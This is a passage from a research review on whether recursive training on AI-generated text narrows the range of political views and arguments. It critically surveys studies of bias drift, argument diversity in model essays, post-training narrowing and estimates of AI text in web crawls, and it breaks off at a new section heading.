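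The measurements could also miss a very rare view, because the researchers evaluated only 250 generated texts at a time. A position found in 1% of the output would appear in two or three of those texts on average, and in none of them about 8% of the time. The judge's quality scores for stories had a correlation of about 0.52 with human ratings, similar to that of an earlier automated judge, but the researchers report no such check for the political scores.

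The results are also harder to interpret because the experiment can't separate the effects of the decoding settings from those of the training data. The models generated text at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, but with a cut-off that removed any token less than a fifth as probable as the top one.

### News articles that moved to the right

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found a drift in the opposite direction. (They are a different team from Wang, Niu and Li, who proved the convergence theorem.) They selected 1,518 political articles from US media outlets, 506 each from outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left, center and right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the articles, had it write continuations of 64-token passages, trained it further on those continuations and repeated this for ten generations.

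They also trained a classifier to label articles as left, center or right. On articles it hadn't seen, it scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that weights the three classes equally. GPT-2's continuations leaned right even though the articles were balanced, and this lean grew over the generations.

Wang and colleagues used a simulation to explain how balanced data can produce a growing lean. They started with a curve averaging 0.6, which represented a biased pretrained model, and tried to learn a true distribution averaging 0.5. When each round gave more weight to values that were more likely under the previous curve, the result moved toward 0.6 and narrowed over ten generations. Without this weighting, it stayed near the true distribution. Pretrained weights, which helped Le's models keep rare words, can therefore also pull a model's output toward the lean it learned in pretraining.

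The political test also depended on decoding. The reported right-leaning bias was in text that GPT-2 generated deterministically, without random sampling. Taori and Hashimoto found that deterministic output makes feedback loops less stable.

The two published versions of *Bias Amplification* differ on whether accumulating older text helps. In 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported that accumulation effectively reduced both model collapse and the growth in bias. In the peer-reviewed version (2025), they concluded that the growth in bias persists even when model collapse is mitigated. The later conclusion fits the earlier calculation, in which accumulation didn't stop selection from shrinking a position's share.

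These labels are a rough guide to opinion. AllSides rates outlets, so a neutral report from a right-leaning outlet counted as right-leaning in the classifier's training data. The drift could partly be a change in journalistic style. Each class supplied a third of the articles, so none was a minority. The study shows that one side can increase its share without starting with more text, but it doesn't show what happens to a view that starts with a small share.

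It is unclear why GPT-2 moved right when the models of Kovač and colleagues mostly moved toward the center or the left. GPT-2 is an older model, and it carried its weights over from one generation to the next. The text, labels and decoding also differed between the studies. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that recursive training inherently pushes models in one political direction.

### Biographies of men and women

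In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the next round's training text. In one version, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. The researchers ran each version both with weights carried over from the previous round and with weights reset each time. As a control, which the political studies lack, they also trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies.

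In the test, the model chose between a person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men and on women. The equal-opportunity gap is the square root of the average squared difference, in percentage points. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing gets about 25% right. Each cell in the table gives the equal-opportunity gap and then the MMLU score.

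| Rounds after the first training on human text | Human text only | Openings, weights kept | Examples, weights kept | Openings, weights reset | Examples, weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 16.4 / 41.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 16.4 / 40.7 |
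| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.2 / 39.8 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 19.7 / 39.4 |
| 5 | not reported | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 17.9 / 39.1 | 18.9 / 37.3 |

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* argues that bias grows before general performance deteriorates. The first synthetic round supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four versions while MMLU fell by at most 1.6 points. In the control, which was trained repeatedly on human text, the gap never rose above its starting value, so the synthetic text seems to have widened the gap.

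The argument is weaker after that, because MMLU scores were already falling by the second round in the versions that kept their weights. The version with openings scored 33.8 after four rounds, only slightly below the control's 34.6, so most of its loss of general knowledge probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, not from synthetic text.

In the version with examples and kept weights, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then returned almost to where it started, while the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. The model's accuracy at identifying professions also fell, from 80% to 72%. The gap presumably narrowed because the model was getting worse at the task overall, so a small gap doesn't always mean fair treatment.

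The researchers also cite improving perplexity as a sign that standard measures miss the problem. But they calculated perplexity on the text the model had just trained on, so lower values mean that the model fit that text better, not that it got better at predicting new human writing. In the control, perplexity also fell, from 16.1 to 12.0, even as MMLU dropped.

Other measures changed less consistently. One test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to another version of it, with 50% meaning no preference. The score started at 57.8%. In the version with openings and kept weights, it rose to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%. The tables give one value per round, without an estimate of the variation between runs, and results for individual professions vary widely across rounds. In the fourth round of that same version, the language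 model was 21 points better at recognizing female models than male models, but in the fifth it was 24 points better at recognizing the men.

The results by profession are the closest this study comes to testing rarity. In the test set, men account for about 9% of the nurses and women for about 10% of the rappers. The model was initially 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses, and after five rounds with openings and kept weights it was 43 points less accurate. Over the same rounds, its accuracy gap against female rappers shrank from 15 points to 5. The two groups were about equally rare but had opposite outcomes, which would be surprising if rarity alone determined the result. The researchers attribute the changes for nurses and several other professions to associations already in the corpus.

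### Images of minority groups

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, report the complete loss of a minority group, but in images, not text. They trained chains of image generators on four datasets, each generator learning from the previous one's output. In each generation, classifiers labeled 1,000 generated images by social group and by the category of interest, such as whether a face was "attractive". In the two datasets of digits, color stood in for social group.

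In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs grouped by gender, the minority's share of the generated images fell to 0%. The groups kept their shares in FairFace, a collection of faces chosen for its balance of race and gender, though those images also deteriorated badly.

The digit datasets diverged too. In one, the images came to resemble an "8" or all the digits on top of one another. Because 8 counts as a high digit, the high-digit category took over, while both colors survived in about equal numbers. In the other, images that had the majority color and belonged to the favored category made up 60% of the output. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict which kind of content will dominate. Replacing half of the synthetic training data with real data greatly slowed the deterioration.

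The 0% count depends on how the classifiers labeled increasingly poor images. For CelebA and FairFace, the generated images stopped being useful for training other models within one to five generations. A classifier must assign even a blurred face to some group, so the group shares in late generations may partly reflect how the classifier labels unclear images.

The researchers also tried to counteract the losses by drawing a quarter to a third more samples than they needed and choosing a more balanced set for training. When used to train chains of classifiers, this method reduced unfairness on three datasets but not on FairFace, where the first generator had already failed to produce adequate images of six of the seven racial groups. The extra samples therefore contained too few adequate images of those groups to choose from.

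### The missing test

These four studies and the experiments on rare words and facts don't track the share of a labeled minority position from one generation to the next, and they don't count arguments. They therefore don't directly show whether a minority view disappears or survives under recursive training.

Kovač and colleagues' setup would need only modest changes to measure the loss of minority views. A researcher could build a corpus on one contested question, with 1% of the texts taking the minority side, and report the share of texts on each side instead of an average lean. People would have to check the stance labels, especially for texts that a model marks as neutral. A control without synthetic text would show how much of any loss comes from fine-tuning a model once, and a second corpus with a 10% minority would show whether the retention factor falls as a position gets rarer.

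Such a test would need many more than 250 texts per generation. If a position makes up 1% of the training text, a retention factor of 0.9 would lower its share of the output to 0.9%. A researcher would have to label about 40,000 texts for that drop to be twice the typical sampling error. About 1,600 would be enough to detect a retention factor of 0.5.

Arguments can disappear while a position keeps its share, but tracking them would take more work. A researcher would first need a list of the distinct arguments in the human texts and a rule for deciding when two passages make the same argument.

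## Comparing the arguments of people and of models

No recursive-training experiment has yet counted arguments, but researchers have counted them in text written by current models. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five models on the same public debates. The study did not retrain any model on the essays, so the comparison covers only a single round of generation.

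### Deciding when two essays make the same argument

Kim and colleagues took the human essays from two archives. They used 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers answered the same question. These essays had a median length of 352 words. The other 448 essays came from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review, where contributors reply to a lead essay, with a median length of 1,150 words. Kim and colleagues left out questions whose answers change quickly with events.

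They then generated 23,381 essays on the same questions with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt contained only the question and produced one essay per request. The diversified prompt asked for a set of essays at once, as different from one another as possible. The position-guided prompt gave the model one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography.

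Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main and supporting arguments. It then compared pairs from the same debate and labeled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues count the first two labels as the same argument. Two of the researchers also labeled 100 pairs by hand. Their judgments of whether a pair made the same argument matched 90% of the time, and the model's matched each of theirs 93% of the time. Exact labels matched only 63% to 72% of the time, so the judgment of whether arguments are the same is more reliable than the four-way scale.

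An argument is unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Larger groups produce more matches, so the researchers calculated the expected rate of unique arguments for equal samples of up to five. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument. If a random sample of five includes one of them, there is a 50% chance that it also includes the other, so each argument counts as half unique.

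### Where people differ and models converge

| Arguments compared | Unique among people | Unique among models, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six Boston Review forums from May 2025 onward | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

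The recent forums are only a partial test of whether the models were repeating debates from their training data. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but only one clearly appeared after GPT-5.5's ended, and only one after Claude's. The makers of the other two models publish no cut-off dates.

The 3.4% figure makes individual models look narrower than they are. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays on a debate to the most typical argument, then compared the five models' arguments. Suppose 40% of documents make one argument and six other arguments have 10% each. Given enough essays, a model that reproduced these shares perfectly would usually be represented by the 40% argument. Five such models would all be represented by it and score 0%, although none had lost any of the seven arguments. The New York Times debates had only about five essays per model, which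 makes the representative argument less predictable, so this effect probably explains only part of the gap.

In the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' typical arguments matched something a human writer had argued. On the 97 questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. The models also opposed the proposition less often, in 34.5% of essays compared with 43.1%. The labeling model agreed with a researcher on only 14 of 20 stances, so small differences in stance mean little.

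When prompted for variety, the models supported the proposition in 49.6% of essays, close to the human share of 49.7%, but only 66.4% of their essays took a strong stance. Balance between two sides is a poor measure of how many viewpoints the essays cover. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark in which covering more viewpoints was associated with lower political neutrality scores.

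### Are Americans too obsessed with cleanliness?

Nine people answered this question for the New York Times. The table shows some of their main arguments, along with two that only models made.

| Main argument | People (of 9) | Models, plain prompt (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
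| Social change in the 19th century began the obsession, and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trying to control every mess is futile, and peace comes from accepting disorder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred and needs more than a psychological explanation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
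| Sterile habits get in the way of human connection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are not too clean, because their habits lapse in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the plain prompt, all five models gave the compromise that two of the nine people had defended. When asked for variety, four models gave the arguments about hand washing and advertising. The less obvious arguments, about culture, disorder and religion, each came from one model.

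Across all the New York Times debates, a single model asked for variety recovered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini) of the distinct main arguments that people had made. The five models together recovered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person. These figures imply that about a fifth of the distinct arguments had more than one human author. In the Boston Review forums, the five models together recovered 63.1%.

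An argument counts as "recovered" if even one model essay makes it, which is a generous standard. In the cleanliness debate, the five models wrote a total of 45 essays when asked for variety. The religious argument would count as recovered even if it appeared in only one of them, a share of about 2%, compared with 11% of the human essays.

Some of the human arguments didn't appear in any model's output. In a debate about corporate research funding, two of the four writers argued that company money can't replace federal support for basic research, an argument none of the models produced. The models also converged on points that no panelist had raised. Asked about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five produced the argument that an influx of tech workers is needed to correct poor public services. Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of the arguments generated for variety on the New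 York Times debates matched no human argument. Kim and colleagues did not judge the quality of the arguments, so some of these may be worthwhile additions.

The human panelists probably repeated one another less often than a random group of opinion writers would, because editors invited them and presumably wanted people who would disagree. In the full panels, about 62% of writers made a main argument that no other panelist made. The other panelists therefore covered only about 38% of the writers' main arguments, which is less than one model covered when asked for variety. The study doesn't show how many of a panel's arguments a second, independently chosen panel would also make.

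*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) includes that kind of comparison for creative tasks. A human response counted as covered if a model's response had a similar embedding. A second human sample of the same size covered about 89% of the first. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged 35% on unusual uses for everyday objects, 39% on a word-association task and 47% on Harry Potter fan fiction. The models fell furthest behind the second human sample on responses unlike most others. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks, but it remained well below the human level. These results make it less likely that odd panels explain the whole gap in the debates, although the tasks tested imagination, not opinion.

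### Different reasons for the same position

Kim and colleagues also looked at 16 New York Times debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. Even there, 41.0% of the people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking for variety raised the models' figure to 22.9%. When one model wrote from the perspectives of different human writers, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique. The size of the gap depends on how similar two arguments must be to count as the same. If they must be equivalent, 94.9% of people's supporting arguments are unique, compared with 60.6% of the models' with the plain prompt.

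People and models also supported their arguments differently. People tended to name a case, such as the flood protection that failed during Hurricane Sandy, or a specific remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often referred to what "research indicates" or recommended an abstract reform. In the dam example, essays against the dam would still mention sediment but no longer the survey or its figure.

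*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports a similar difference for book reviews. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of invented reviewers, its reviews covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers discussed. Coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower for every model. Reviews can therefore cover nearly every topic but still miss the combinations that make up a particular reader's view.

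### What automated evaluators reward

Selection after writing could widen these gaps. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including two reward models of the kind developers use in preference tuning. Across 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument also appeared in another essay with those whose main argument appeared only once. All six evaluators favored the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates among human essays and 62% to 72% among model essays. Eleven of these twelve results were statistically significant.

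The researchers also made 550 pairs of human and model essays that had equivalent main arguments. Both reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate. Three other evaluators did so in 89% to 96% of debates, and a reward model for creative writing was evenly split.

Filtering text with most of these evaluators would therefore favor common arguments and let in more synthetic text. These percentages can't be converted directly into retention factors, because they count debates, not individual choices between two texts. Common arguments may be common because they are good. An evaluator that scored only argument quality also preferred them, in 62% of debates among the human essays.

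### Narrow answers, but less narrow than before

The debates show how five models wrote in 2026, but not whether models are getting narrower. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, such as free speech and the Berlin Wall. Each model answered 200 kinds of request about every topic. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims with the same meaning.

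Their diversity score is the exponential of the entropy of the claims, which gives the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. Two claims with equal shares score 2, while two with shares of 99% and 1% score only about 1.06.

Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen. Even so, the best model, GPT-5, averaged a diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic. Giving models search results raised their scores by about 70% on average, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit may depend on people having written the source pages. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, and the researchers suspect this is because they memorize more and so repeat the same text more often.

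The rising trend is evidence against the idea that each generation of models is narrower than the last. It provides little evidence about rare views, which hardly affect the score. The study also left out obscure topics, where rarely seen evidence is most at risk of being lost, and a false claim raises the score as much as a true one. For topics tied to particular countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language version in five of eight countries, and in no country did they match the local-language version better by a statistically significant margin.

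Users normally see little of the range of answers a model can give. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested ten models on requests with many correct answers. Ten requests to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers produced only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. Ten requests to write about a notable member of some profession produced between 1.9 and 4 different names on average, depending on the model. Asking for several names at once, or for further alternatives, produced more. For some models and tasks, plain requests produced only about 1% of the answers that persistent questioning could. These tests covered examples and proofs, but the same gap could arise wherever users ask a question once and publish the answer.

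### How tuning narrows the opinions models express

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which base models, which have only been pretrained, roughly matched the mix of opinions in their training text. Post-training, the stages that follow, makes a model follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Several recent studies measure its effect on the range of answers models give.

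*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 12 countries. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that were 1.22 times as spread out as people's, while every tuned model's answers were less spread out than people's. In the Tulu tuning sequence, training on example responses removed about half of the spread and barely improved accuracy. Preference tuning then restored a little of the spread.

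Models show a related weakness in tasks that don't involve opinions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the gap between the proportions in a model's choices and the proportions it was meant to produce. For OLMo-2, the gap grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of tuning. The base models weren't reliable either, but a model that can't produce a 90/10 split when it is meant to is unlikely to give a view held by 10% of people its proper share when no split is specified.

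*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) isolated the effect on values by training three models to prefer one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't describe released models, whose tuning combines many aims.

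Model output can become less varied without losing opinions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of the Olmo 3 model through tuning. On some tasks nearly all of the lost variety consisted of errors, and on others most of it was among correct answers. The composition of the tuning data affected when the loss happened. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models also give answers that are too uniform when they predict individual survey responses, so part of the effect comes from the prediction task itself. Answers to questions that divide political parties kept nearly normal variation, while answers to questions of personal judgment lost much of theirs.

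### Why low coverage is not a retention factor

The debate study measured neither of the two shares that an argument's retention factor compares. A panel of five gives each writer 20% of the discussion, however rare that writer's argument is elsewhere. Suppose an argument appears in only 0.1% of the web documents on a question. A model with a retention factor of 1 would make it in one essay in 1,000 on average, so a sample of five essays would miss it 99.5% of the time even though the model had retained it perfectly.

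The stance figures come closer to a retention factor because they compare shares. The models opposed the proposition 0.8 times as often as people did, but that ratio is a retention factor only if the training text was split in the same way as the panels, which nobody has checked. Comparisons with surveys have the same limitation, because surveys measure what people think, not what the training text contains. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 55% of people surveyed prefer one remedy for income inequality, while a model gives that answer 99% of the time. The other answers fall from 45% to 1%, a ratio of about 0.02.

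People who use a model to write an opinion piece often have an opinion already, and someone who opposes a dam will ask for the case against it. Their position then reaches the published text even if the model would not have taken it unprompted. The supporting arguments are more likely to be lost, because the models gave a narrower range of reasons than people did, even when given a writer's position and background. The same training loop could therefore have a retention factor near 1 for positions and a much lower one for the arguments behind them.

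Researchers could measure both factors with a model whose training data are public. They would label the positions and arguments in the training documents on one question, then collect thousands of essays from the model, using the kinds of prompts people actually write. Measuring the model's essays before and after tuning would show where any loss occurs. Comparing arguments pair by pair would be expensive. Kim and colleagues spent about $300 on 294,765 comparisons of supporting arguments in 30 debates. At that price, comparing one argument from each of 10,000 documents with every other would cost about $50,000 per question. Checking each document against a fixed list of known arguments would cost far less.

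## How much AI-generated text reaches real training corpora

Researchers set the share of model-written text in laboratory experiments on recursive training, but they have to estimate it on the web. They do this by sampling pages and running them through a detector, a program that predicts whether a language model wrote a text. Many samples come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has regularly scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan, or crawl, as an open archive. Developers pretrain many language models on filtered versions of this archive.

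### How many pages contain AI text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text in the last crawl contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At that pace, it would pass 50% in late 2029.

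The 24% covers everything in the crawl, including pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT. The share among new pages is higher. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, at most one per site. By mid-2025, their detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

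Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a similar figure for recent pages in Common Crawl. They sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls for the Pew Research Center, a US research organization. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of all pages and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. According to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of the web.

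Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, reported a much higher figure in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025). Its detector found some AI text on 74.2% of 900,000 new English pages from April 2025, each from a different domain.

| Survey | Pages | Any AI text | Fully AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 crawl, all languages | 24% | not separated |
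| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 crawl, English only | 33% | not separated |
| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 crawl, English | 10% | not separated |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same crawl, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | not separated |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | 35% | about 18% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | 74% | 2.5% |

Law's 74% includes pages where the detector flagged only a small part of the text as AI-generated. Law sorted the mixed pages into bands by their share of AI text. If each mixed page is placed at the middle of its band, AI text makes up between a quarter and a third of an average page, depending on whether the published band shares refer to all pages or only to mixed ones. That is close to the other figures for new pages. But Law gives no error rates for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to launch as a product.

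The difference between generated and assisted text matters for minority views. If someone writes an argument against the dam and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the opinion is still human, but the page can count toward Visokay and colleagues' 24%. Dolezal and colleagues show this split only in a chart, but Root Nation's *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?*, a news report on their study, gives 35.3% for all AI text in May 2025 and 17.6% for fully generated text. If half of the 24% were also fully generated, that would be about 12% of pages.

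Other estimates are higher. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios also reports an analysis of 65,000 web addresses by the company Graphite, which covered only new articles. It found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two have stayed roughly level since. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that AI generated roughly 30% of the internet's content in 2025, but Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply only about 15% of pages in mid-2025.

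### Why two surveys of one archive disagree

Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is about three times that of Bestvater and colleagues, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector, Open Pangram. Part of the gap comes from which pages they counted. Visokay and colleagues required 500 characters of text, which only 58% of the captures in their archive had, while Bestvater and colleagues' Pew methodology describes no minimum length. If all the AI pages in the Pew sample were among the longer 58%, then 10% of all pages would be about 17% of the longer ones.

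Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged without correcting for its errors, while Visokay and colleagues estimated how often the detector errs and corrected for it. On a benchmark of fully AI-generated English text, the detector caught 72% at the threshold they used. Correcting for the missed 28% would raise the 17% figure to somewhat over 20%.

Bestvater and colleagues also seem to have used a stricter threshold. At their setting, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by humans. The same detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from before 2022 in Visokay and colleagues' sample. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, especially on pages that mix human and machine writing. Visokay and colleagues' 24% is therefore probably more accurate, though that depends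 on how well their correction works.

The commercial detectors seem more accurate, but the tests suggesting this are small. Dolezal and colleagues report that theirs, Pangram v3, made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. They tested 20 AI texts and 20 human ones in each length range, and a perfect score on 20 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Pew compared the open detector with a later commercial version on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Most pages are human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

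### Where the AI text is

Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many important sites link to. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021. AI text appeared on 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order, with lower percentages.

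The least central groups are small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, including a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Most such pages don't discuss contested questions. The relevant figure for a minority position is the share of AI text among documents that discuss its question, and none of these surveys sorts pages by question. Visokay and colleagues cite the nearest figure, from an audit of 186,000 articles in 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets.

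Local sites also hold much of the low-frequency evidence. The silt survey in the dam example is more likely to be on a county history page than on Wikimedia. AI text can change what surrounds such a page without deleting it. If the owner of a small site replaces old pages with generated ones, evidence could disappear from later crawls, though earlier crawls would still contain it.

These shares of AI text are lower than in most laboratory loops. Le's mixture with the least AI text was 50% fresh human text, whereas about three-quarters of crawled pages are human-written. The closest laboratory condition is Kovač and colleagues' synthetic ratio of 1/4, at which quality and diversity still declined on the larger tweet collection. If 24% of the mixture is AI text, and that text expresses a position half as often as human text does (a retention factor of 0.5), a position found in 1% of human documents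 would appear in about 0.88% of the mixture.

### Have views on the web narrowed?

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI text reduces "the range of unique ideas and diverse viewpoints" online. They turned each page into an embedding and calculated the average similarity between pairs of pages in each monthly sample. Pages tended to be more alike in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47 across 33 months (p = 0.004). Pages classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average similarity of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for other pages.

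From this they infer that the online Overton window, the range of opinions people treat as acceptable, may be narrowing. The measurement doesn't support that inference, because embeddings depend heavily on subject matter. AI text is most common on commercial domains, and a growing number of similar product pages would raise average similarity even if the range of positions on every disputed question stayed the same. Both averages are also close to zero, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way.

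The monthly correlation may also reflect other trends, because the AI share rose almost steadily during the period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, found that English Wikipedia articles had been growing more alike since 2013, well before the public began to use language models. They suggest that earlier neural networks for translation and text normalization were the cause, but they didn't test this. They also attribute some of the fluctuations to differences in sample size between years.

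Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between AI text and either uniform style or factual errors. AI pages were more cheerful, however, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. This difference could matter for dissent, since objections tend to be negative in tone, but it could also reflect the amount of advertising among AI pages. To tell whether advertising explains it, researchers would have to compare AI and human pages on the same disputed question.

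### From the crawl to the training set

These surveys describe the raw archive, not the text developers train models on. Before training, developers choose which crawls to use, extract the main text, remove duplicates, filter for quality and mix in text from other sources. Each step can change the share of AI text and the share of text expressing a minority view.

Common Crawl keeps its old archives, so the share of AI pages in a corpus depends heavily on which crawls a developer uses. Pooling all 71 crawls since 2019 would give roughly 7% AI pages, compared with 24% from the latest crawl alone. This estimate is based on reported growth rates and assumes crawls of similar size at regular intervals. Removing duplicate pages from the pooled crawls raises the AI share above 7%, because an old human page may appear in dozens of crawls and a new AI page in only a few.

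Filtering could raise or lower the AI share of a training set. If a quality filter passed 60% of AI pages and 40% of human ones, because generated text is fluent and tidy, a crawl with 24% AI pages would yield a training set with 32%. An increase seems plausible, since both reward models that Kim and colleagues tested scored AI essays higher than human essays that made the same argument. A filter designed to remove AI text, with the open detector's error rates, would instead cut the AI share of English-only pages from 33% to about 13%.

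Such a filter would also discard human writing, especially from bilingual pages. Visokay and colleagues ran the open detector on pages from before 2022, which they treat as human-written. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the writing. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period, so these losses are avoidable, but its developer charges by the word.

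This is direct evidence that an automated filter can remove one group's writing at a higher rate, though the group is defined by language and the filter is an AI detector. Jarvis and colleagues argue more broadly that automated curation may remove "authentic but rare or reclaimed language" while keeping synthetic or dominant content. They consider this mechanism likely but don't measure it. Their argument gets some support from outlier removal, a common cleaning step that Satharasi and Iyengar recommend, along with deduplication, for improving training data. An outlier can be an unusual argument as well as a corrupted page. Le's reference-model filter removed nearly all rare words in much the same way.

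Developers also license books, news archives and other material that crawlers can't reach. These sources raise the human-written share of the corpus, but they contain only what publishers accepted, so they add little text expressing views that survive mainly on personal sites.

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining but probably not the later stages, because developers mostly use newly generated data for those. This protects post-training from contaminated web pages, but not from recursive training. When a model writes the examples that developers use to tune the next model, its output reaches that model more directly than it would through the web, where a person usually chooses the question and decides whether to publish the answer. Measuring web contamination therefore misses some of the model output that reaches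 a new model.

### Small languages

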